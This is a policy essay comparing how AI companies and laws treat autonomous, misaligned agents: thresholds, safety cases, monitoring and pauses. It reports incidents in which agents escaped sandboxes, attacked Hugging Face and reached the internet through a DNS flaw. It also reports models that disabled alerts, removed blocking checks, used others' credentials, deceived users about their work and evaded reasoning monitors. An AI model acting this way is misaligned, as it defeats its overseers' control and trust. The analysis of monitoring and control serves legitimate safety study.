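Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. On 5 February, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed misalignment safeguards, saying that it lacked evidence of long-range autonomy. Neither company could measure its threshold or condition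 well. Anthropic did some of the extra work anyway, though writing a report takes much less work than putting new safeguards in place.

Google DeepMind's first autonomy threshold also concerned replication. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, had thresholds in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the autonomy threshold, which a model reached if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. As in OpenAI's beta framework, the category covered something narrower than its name, autonomy, suggested.

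Google DeepMind had dropped its autonomy threshold by February 2025. The second version of its framework dealt mainly with misuse and treated agency as a "cross-cutting" capability, which evaluators consider when they assess other risks. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a reason for the change. OpenAI made a similar change two months later, but Google DeepMind also added an exploratory section on deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developer didn't intend.

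Google DeepMind's safety guidelines divided deception into two levels. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's new AI safety guidelines aim to stop systems from outsmarting humans*, automated monitoring could deal with simple deception, but Google DeepMind was still researching how to handle the more advanced kind.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its rules for AI research to cover misalignment. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) give two reasons in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*: models at these capability levels have the potential for "undirected action", and companies are likely to build them into the development and deployment of AI. Undirected action is essentially autonomy, so Google DeepMind had brought autonomy back as a reason to worry about research models, but without giving it a threshold.

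### Thresholds for sabotage and stealth

Google DeepMind added a lower threshold for misalignment in April 2026. It belongs to a new class, tracked capability levels, which cover significant harm that falls short of the severe harm addressed by the company's existing critical levels. Flynn and colleagues say the new class will help the company spot less extreme risks sooner.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the new level "Stealth and Situational Awareness". A model reaches it if it can discover and use relevant details of its own deployment and get around basic oversight to the point where, assuming no additional safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

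Under this wording, Google DeepMind has to show that a model has not reached the level. If its tests are too weak to settle the question, the model counts as having reached it. The unconditional reading of OpenAI's cybersecurity rule would put the same burden of proof on OpenAI.

However, an agent can be capable of stealth without long-range autonomy, or the reverse. Suppose one agent can run a company's accounts for a month but leaves every action in a log that it lacks the skill to alter. Another can disable a monitor in ten minutes but loses track of any longer job. Only the second would be likely to reach Google DeepMind's level. This makes sense if the concern is whether people can stop the agent, but the level would not cover an agent that makes unintentional mistakes for a month.

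Once a model reaches the level, Google DeepMind has to assess the remaining misalignment risk periodically. The assessment covers the model's propensities as well as its abilities, and includes high-risk uses inside the company, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. If the risk is unacceptable, Google DeepMind adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. It can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. Evidence for that judgment is hard to trust, because a model at this level is by definition able to get around oversight.

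*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the tracked levels but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. In version 3.4, which took effect in July, the category closest to long-range autonomy is "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers systems that meet all of these conditions:

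- People rely on them heavily.
- They have extensive access to sensitive assets.
- They have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for autonomous, goal-directed operation.
- Together, these make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

Anthropic calls this a "capability or usage threshold", so it depends partly on how much autonomy people give a model. The same model could be below the threshold when it answers customers' questions and above it when it helps to train its successor. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might manipulate its successors' training or the evidence about their safety. A later version of the risk could arise in governments.

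Anthropic describes how the damage would start but not the catastrophe it would lead to. It therefore requires only part of a pathway to harm, much as OpenAI does for self-improvement.

Anthropic recommends that any frontier developer with models at this threshold make a strong argument that the models won't carry out such sabotage. When the danger is barely plausible, it may be enough to show that the model isn't capable of it. Later, the argument would probably have to include limits on what the model can access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive people.

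Anthropic's commitments for itself are weaker. It expects to meet the recommended standard but doesn't guarantee it, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It promises to describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring, and the overall risk in a Risk Report every three to six months. It also commits to delaying development as needed if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic hasn't matched them.

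Anthropic has a reporting rule that comes very close to tracking autonomy as a risk of its own. Any model it uses internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" counts as posing enough new risk to be included in a Risk Report. The company knows how it is using the model, so nobody has to estimate the model's time horizon or identify a harm. The rule covers only research and requires only an analysis, but it avoids the measurement problem that left OpenAI's condition without a trigger.

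### Thresholds for AI research

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both reserve their most demanding safeguards against autonomous models for automated AI research. A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. A doubling of the rate of AI progress also meets the threshold if it is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

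Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms, which multiplies the effective scale of training by 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer going at double speed would need a factor of 81, not 18, in one year.

In July, Anthropic also clarified that a model doesn't cross the threshold merely by keeping the rate of progress constant as other sources of progress slow down, even if the rate would be much lower without AI. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself. The clarification makes sense for that purpose, but a company in this position would already depend heavily on autonomous research agents. The sabotage threshold would have to cover the risk from those agents.

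Google DeepMind has two comparable critical levels. A model reaches the first if the company has used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Before external release or high-risk internal use, Google DeepMind must produce a safety case, a reasoned argument that the severe risks are acceptably low. It also recommends stronger security for the model's weights, which protects against theft and against a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere.

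Google DeepMind can judge these levels partly from its own records. It doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into machine-learning research than it does, so its own progress is good evidence of what the model can contribute. It lacks this advantage with weapons, where a determined outsider might get more out of a model than the company's testers do. Developers also lack it when measuring an agent's ability to run a long fraud.

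Google DeepMind, like Meta, derives its critical levels from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. But it treats AI research as a risk without naming a specific disaster it could lead to, as Meta does with loss of control. Its reason is that AI research could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general.

### Crimes and levels of damage in the law

Many of these ideas moved from company policies into law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers then had to decide how much damage autonomy must threaten to cause before a legal duty applies.

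SB 53, the law at issue in the Midas Project's complaint, requires a company's safety framework to cover catastrophic risks. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
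- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's law covers autonomous conduct only if it is a listed type of wrongdoing and causes a set level of damage, but evasion of control has to meet only the damage condition. An agent that escaped and then caused a billion-dollar accident could therefore fall under the law even if nothing it did resembled a listed crime.

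The attack on Hugging Face met only one of the two conditions. It was a cyberattack that no human was overseeing, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. Because the law concerns risk, the attack could still be evidence that a similar model might cause enough damage to reach that threshold.

California requires developers to report some incidents even if nobody has been hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, if the incident shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The state can thus learn about a dangerous loss of control before it leads to a crime, but only if the developer notices the deception.

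The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Loss of control counts even if it doesn't lead to a listed crime or to a set number of deaths or amount of damage. Developers define their own risk tiers, test their models against them, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

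The code therefore requires companies to consider loss of control but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. A company can do little at first, as Microsoft did. Its 2025 framework tracked only weapons, cyberoperations and autonomy. In February 2026, after the EU code and the two state laws, Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation, but it set no thresholds for either and wrote that it was still researching how to evaluate them. Its autonomy thresholds, which predate those laws, are still much more specific.

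Compliance is also a weak guarantee of safety. METR (2025) published a safety framework template based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, but warned that it didn't consider the template state of the art or expect it to reduce risks to acceptable levels.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally covered a wider range of crimes than California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered autonomous conduct that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person committed it. Arson would have qualified, for example, though it isn't on California's list. The conduct also had to cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model acting without a user's request could count as a reportable safety incident if this provided evidence of increased risk. New York later amended the act to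 bring it closer to California's law, so the 2025 wording is mainly of interest as a broader alternative that lawmakers considered.

### The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators

OpenAI had to respond to these rules while its Preparedness Framework still left autonomy untracked. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 lists loss of control as one of four risk categories. OpenAI defines loss of control much as the EU code does, and includes two items that also appear in California's law: evading the controls of a developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be one of the four listed crimes if a person did it.

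OpenAI describes three tiers:

- Tier 1: the model reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but not at the level of an expert. It deceives people only in narrow situations where someone has strongly prompted it to.
- Tier 2: the model is broadly equivalent to an expert carrying out complex, sustained tasks. It can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning.
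- Tier 3: the model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can operate autonomously for extended periods. Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control. One example is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while people actively try to stop it.

The tiers combine long-range autonomy, replication and the undermining of safeguards, which OpenAI made separate research categories in 2025. Combining them addresses the objection that autonomy is harmless by itself, but makes some models hard to classify. For example, OpenAI doesn't say how it would classify a model that can do an expert's work for weeks but can't hide anything from a monitor.

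In practice, the framework requires OpenAI to do the following for a model it plans to release:

1. Test the model and judge its tier, much as the Preparedness Framework requires for tracked categories.
2. Estimate how severe and how likely the harm is.
3. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable with the planned safeguards. If it isn't, OpenAI can't deploy the model until further safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently.
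4. Document why the risk is acceptable and what could make that justification fail.
5. Consider at least every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update.

A poor result on loss of control can therefore stop a release under this framework, whereas a high score on long-range autonomy can't do so by itself under the Preparedness Framework. But no tier has its own safeguards, and OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. How strict the rule is also depends on what level of risk the company decides is acceptable.

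The framework is also weaker on internal use, where the most serious OpenAI incident of 2026 took place. It covers released models and, "in some cases", internal models that might circumvent oversight, but OpenAI doesn't specify which cases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running on an unreleased research model, so whether the framework applied to them depended on the "in some cases" clause.

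OpenAI's two documents have different purposes, so they don't contradict each other. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may use other definitions of catastrophic risk and may go beyond the law. But on autonomy, the document OpenAI wrote to meet legal minimums has the more developed rules. In 2025, OpenAI kept long-range autonomy off the tracked list because its threat models were immature. A year later, it was prepared to estimate the severity and probability of losing control of a model, using tiers that it admitted might change substantially. OpenAI was evidently able to write thresholds despite immature threat models once it had a legal reason to do so.

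In the governance framework, OpenAI also says it treats models as having crossed a threshold when it is "unable to rule out" that they have. OpenAI applied this cautious standard to GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability but not to its autonomy.

The table compares the current rules, with OpenAI's research category in the last row.

| Document | Category | Specific harm required? | Threshold | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
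| Microsoft | Advanced autonomy | No | High: several days of general work, or most expert-level coding, without help | Stronger security and review; no deployment until the risk is Medium or lower |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | In part: sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Reliance, access, autonomy and subterfuge make such sabotage plausible | Publish a risk analysis; a strong safety argument is a recommendation |
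| Anthropic | Automated research | No | AI can replace all research staff, or doubles the rate of progress | Monitor all internal AI development, improve security, publish reviewed reports |
| Google DeepMind | Stealth and situational awareness | In part: undermining human control | The company can't rule this out | Periodic risk assessments, with safeguards if the risk is unacceptable |
| Google DeepMind | Machine-learning research | No single harm | AI substantially accelerates progress, or can automate any relevant team | Safety case before release or high-risk internal use; stronger security |
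| EU code of practice | Loss of control | No | Each developer sets its own tiers | Assess the risk and find it acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Yes: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; autonomous conduct must also be a cyberattack or listed crime | The same | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Yes, on lines close to California's since the amendments | Close to California's | Publish and follow a framework; report safety incidents |
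| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Loss of control | No single harm | Three tiers combining autonomy with deception | No deployment unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Long-range autonomy | Yes: a High-level harm from a tracked category | None | Further research; OpenAI disputes whether more follows |

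## Four ways to write autonomy into a safety framework

A developer can make safeguards against autonomous agents depend on a test of autonomy, on autonomy combined with another danger, on a model's general ability, or on how people run the model. With invented numbers, the four rules might read like this:

- Autonomy category: if a model can complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the developer must add safeguards against misalignment, such as a live monitor that can stop the agent, before staff use the model widely or customers get it.
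- Autonomy condition: the developer must add the same safeguards if a model reaches High in cybersecurity and can also carry out a long operation by itself.
- General safety case: before it trains, widely uses or releases any model at least as capable as its current best, the developer must write an argument that the model won't cause severe harm by acting on its own. Senior reviewers have to accept the argument.
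- Operating rules: a live monitor must watch any agent that has tools. No agent in training may reach the internet, and someone must review any session that runs for more than four hours.

Microsoft already has an autonomy category, and OpenAI reads its own cybersecurity rule as containing an autonomy condition.

Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define one as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An argument about an agent that works offline therefore doesn't cover the same agent with an internet connection. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as deployment. A developer could still argue in its safety case that a model lacks autonomy, but it would have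 to make the safety case whether or not anyone had made a finding on autonomy.

### One model under all four rules

Suppose a developer trains a model called Heron. It reaches High in cybersecurity, and its 50% time horizon is nine hours, so it can do about a day's work. On a test of long attacks, it completes 3 out of 10. It does nothing harmful in 3,000 test runs. The developer trains Heron with tools in weeks 1 to 8, tests it in weeks 9 and 10, gives it to 2,000 employees in week 11, and plans to release it in week 16.

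| Rule | When it takes effect | Evidence that triggers it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy category | Week 10 | A time horizon above eight hours | Add misalignment safeguards before week 11 |
| Autonomy condition | Week 10, or never | High in cybersecurity, plus a judgement on the long attacks | Add the same safeguards, if Heron counts as autonomous |
| General safety case | Before week 1, with updates before weeks 11 and 16 | The expectation that Heron will match the current best model | Convince the reviewers, or wait |
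| Operating rules | Week 1 | Heron has tools | Monitor Heron and keep it offline in training; review long sessions |

On this schedule, the autonomy category and the autonomy condition have no effect during training. The developer could test unfinished versions of Heron, but a hacking test is itself risky, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

The outcome under the autonomy condition depends on what the developer has to prove. If the developer has to show that Heron is autonomous, 3 long attacks out of 10 may not be enough, in which case 2,000 people would start using the model without the extra safeguards. If the developer has to show that Heron is not autonomous, the same result means the safeguards apply.

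Heron's clean record matters only for the safety case, and it is weaker evidence than it looks. If Heron did something harmful in one run out of 1,000, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no harm in 3,000 runs, so the tests can't rule out that rate with much confidence. If 2,000 employees each start five sessions a day, about ten of those 10,000 daily sessions could be harmful. In a trial with 20 employees, the same rate would mean one harmful session every ten days. To be equally confident that harmful sessions would be no more frequent than that with all 2,000 employees, the developer would need about 300,000 clean runs.

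This calculation also assumes that Heron behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes a study of models that often reason about whether they are in a test. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect the reverse, so a test can exaggerate a danger as well as hide it. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Tests like these may therefore be more useful for comparing two models than for estimating how often a model will misbehave.

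### What each rule gets wrong

An autonomy category will typically raise a false alarm over a good office agent. A model that can reconcile accounts for nine hours but can't hack has the same time horizon as Heron, so it would need the same safeguards. The category will typically miss a model that hacks well but has a horizon of only four hours. Such a model can do a lot of damage in an afternoon, especially if hundreds of copies work together. The category also delays some useful products, and its tests become expensive as models improve. Timing ten people on one 40-hour task, for example, takes 400 hours of skilled work.

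The autonomy condition produces fewer false alarms but more misses, because two tests have to come out positive. Suppose the tests' errors are independent. If the cyber tests detect 90% of models at High and the autonomy test detects 60% of autonomous models, the developer will catch only 54% of models that are both High and autonomous. But if the tests wrongly flag 10% and 20% of harmless models, both will flag only 2%. A typical false alarm would be a model that can search for bugs for days but can't complete an attack. Heron could easily be a typical miss. The condition adds little safeguard work, but the developer has to maintain two sets of tests and may end up arguing over the wording, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

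A developer that relies on a general safety case may have to hold back a harmless model because it can't gather enough evidence that nothing will go wrong. It may also release a dangerous model because a persuasive argument left out the real danger. The people writing the argument usually want the model to go ahead, and they know more about it than the reviewers do. A safety case also takes a lot of senior staff time, and a company that releases a new model every month would have to spend that time every month.

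Operating rules cause false alarms during ordinary work. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of Heron's 10,000 daily sessions, and one session a day is harmful. Staff would get about 51 alerts a day, of which 50 are false, and might start dismissing them too quickly. When OpenAI announced its safeguards for Astra, it warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but for developers who connect to the model through their own software, the task stops.

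Operating rules typically fail when a condition is present and nobody knows it. Checking whether an agent has internet access is much easier than checking whether it could run a long attack, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both wrong about internet access in 2026. An agent can also change the conditions itself. OpenAI describes an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include the monitor's notifications, so it disabled the security alerts.

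### OpenAI's monitoring of agents with tools

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack mainly with a set of operating rules. Before the attack, the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

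On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. To apply this rule, staff need to know roughly how capable a model is in general and whether it has tools, but not whether it has long-range autonomy.

OpenAI went further for Astra, monitoring every use of the model that involved tools once it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Like the autonomy condition that OpenAI defended in February, this rule combines a cyber finding with a second condition. The second condition is now whether the model is used with tools, which staff can look up.

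OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with several layers. Probes check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. If they find one, a reviewer model reads the agent's reasoning and tool use, and an investigative agent can then read the whole transcript. A person decides how to handle serious cases. Only the probes have to run all the time, which reduces the computing power needed.

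OpenAI put that overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", but the figure doesn't cover work that OpenAI leaves unmonitored. If half of a company's inference needed monitoring, the overhead would be 10% of the total. The overhead also varies a lot between kinds of work, and OpenAI has not published a breakdown.

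In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting something suspicious. If the monitor found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI would page its safety, security and research teams, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Pausing by default is sensible when a pause does little harm. But the two 30-minute periods could together leave an agent running for about an hour, and OpenAI's long-horizon model had found a way out of its sandbox in that time.

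The system seems to have been faster than that in practice. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI built the monitors after studying that attack. A new case came in September, when a model in training used an error in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, to get online. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

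In the September case, the operating rule banning internet access failed because of a gap that OpenAI hadn't noticed, but the rule requiring a monitor worked and limited the consequences.

### Five decisions to stop or hold back

OpenAI also stopped work several times between July and September, for different kinds of reasons.

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide whether it could resume. This was an operating rule because it depended on what the models could reach, not on their test scores.

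The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was closer to a safety case. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and check the safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published beforehand what evidence would be enough, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it had met its own standard.

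OpenAI slowed Astra's release under the existing framework's rule for Critical capability (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The cyber category therefore worked as intended for Astra, but the model that attacked Hugging Face had no Critical cyber rating to trigger a slowdown.

The September escape led OpenAI to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the company did so "at a real competitive cost", though they gave no figure. An incident provides strong evidence, but it comes late as a trigger for a pause.

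In the same month, OpenAI abandoned the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal, says the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. The model also pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools that might be unsafe. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since users wouldn't have wanted the model.

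OpenAI's rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra is awkward for supporters of an autonomy category. The company rejected the model because of what it tended to do, not because it could work alone for longer than its predecessor. A safety case that covered the model's tendencies could have revealed the problem, while a test of autonomy would not have. But such a safety case only works if the developer notices the bad behaviour in testing.

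### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not the model has been found to have autonomy or another dangerous capability. This is the clearest example of a general safety case among OpenAI's measures. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because new abilities keep emerging and the safety argument for a model is unlikely to be as rigorous as one for an aircraft.

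卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the process in detail:

1. The team responsible for the run writes the safety case, covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors the model.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
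4. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within the time allowed.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI carries out a plan for pausing all the affected runs.

The senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for the safety case, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. The written dissent and the individual vetoes are useful because they make people less likely to go along with a run just because the team is enthusiastic. However, everyone with a veto works for the company and has some interest in the run going ahead.

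Under the proposal's operating rules, an unanswered alert triggers the automatic pause, regardless of anyone's opinion of the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should store agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can edit. Developers should also test their containment by having models from the training run attack it, and keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it.

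As The Indian Express notes, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use inside the company or by customers. They would apply to Heron in weeks 1 to 8 but not in week 11, when 2,000 employees start giving it access to their files.

Mowshowitz thought the proposal would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI carried all of it out, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted more people to have vetoes, ideally including the board and members of the technical staff. He also wanted OpenAI to treat an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. This would give the company many more examples to learn from, since most failed attempts do no damage.

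He also still worried about what he calls "the enumeration pattern". A team that writes its safety case by listing dangers and answering each one can miss a danger nobody has thought of, and a list of tracked categories has the same weakness. The safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, but that doesn't remove the weakness. The written dissent might reduce it a little.

### The evidence behind a safety case

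OpenAI's evidence for its safety cases comes from fixed tests, observations of real work, and "auditor" agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. OpenAI acknowledges that rare failures may not show up in everyday use, that monitors miss some of the failures that do, and that its researchers may not use a model the way customers do. The auditors can change a task, see how the model responds, and try again. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that were blocking them, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make this kind of auditing a core source of evidence.

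The evidence may become less reliable as models become more capable. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes OpenAI's safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He expects this kind of monitoring to lose most of its value in the most important cases, although he accepts that monitors with access to the model's actions as well can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape. If he's right, the general safety case and the operating rules will both weaken, because they rely heavily on monitoring. The developer would then have to depend more on sandboxes and on restricting what an agent can reach.

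Outside assessors could make the arguments more trustworthy. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, among them METR and Apollo Research, to complement its safety cases. As Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert OpenAI's intentions.
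- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

None of these claims is that the models are unable to act alone. OpenAI listed lack of autonomy first among the claims that could support a release in its 2025 framework. By late 2026, the assessment focused on what models are inclined to do and whether anyone would notice them doing it.

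Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

### The November rules, from training to release

On 18 November, OpenAI described its safeguards for all three stages of a model's life. During training, when it knows least about the model's alignment, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. As employees and then customers give the model more access, it relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. The safety review between stages resembles a general safety case, because OpenAI has to judge whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access.

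Most of the other measures are operating rules. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that work stops automatically if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. For research work, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. This is a big improvement on the half-hour that staff had in August to rule out a false alarm, but it only helps once the monitor or a person has detected the danger.

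Heron would have a monitor in week 11 under these rules because employees would be using it with tools. Nobody would need to decide whether 3 long attacks out of 10 counts as autonomy. OpenAI has therefore largely avoided the central question in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, at least for monitoring inside the company. It is still unclear how strict the safety review is. OpenAI says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgements, so the company can make some of them without the group.

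### The unfinished rewrite

In August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework so that it brings these safeguards together across training and deployment. No new version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists none among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. Long-range autonomy therefore officially remains a research category with no thresholds.

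OpenAI still rates its models under the old version. On 27 October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported that Terra, which costs half as much as its predecessor, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra. OpenAI's own example of a use for Terra is reading invoices and typing the details into accounting software. Even a cheap office agent can now be rated Critical, so the autonomy condition at High matters in fewer and fewer cases.

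OpenAI can also deal with autonomy as part of another tracked category, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached High in self-improvement. In OpenAI's threat model for that category, which Mowshowitz quotes, an agent doing AI research could alter test results, plant flaws in research software or mislead the researchers, and so corrupt the work on which later safety decisions depend. It might also obtain credentials or a model's weights. OpenAI now considers these dangers of an agent acting without authority under self-improvement, but that category would not cover an agent that did the same things in a bank.

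It matters whether the new rules end up in the framework. California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, but it's less clear that the law covers a blog post about current practice. OpenAI can also change a practice more easily than a published commitment. The question became more pressing in November, when California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI will have the chance to contest these allegations.

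OpenAI's latest proposal is again closer to a general safety case than to an autonomy category. At the end of November, Altman and Brockman suggested that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The thresholds would depend mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor the model. Developers can measure perplexity without guessing at a threat model, but it doesn't change when an employee gives an agent new tools or leaves it running all weekend. Developers would therefore still need operating rules alongside a threshold of this kind.
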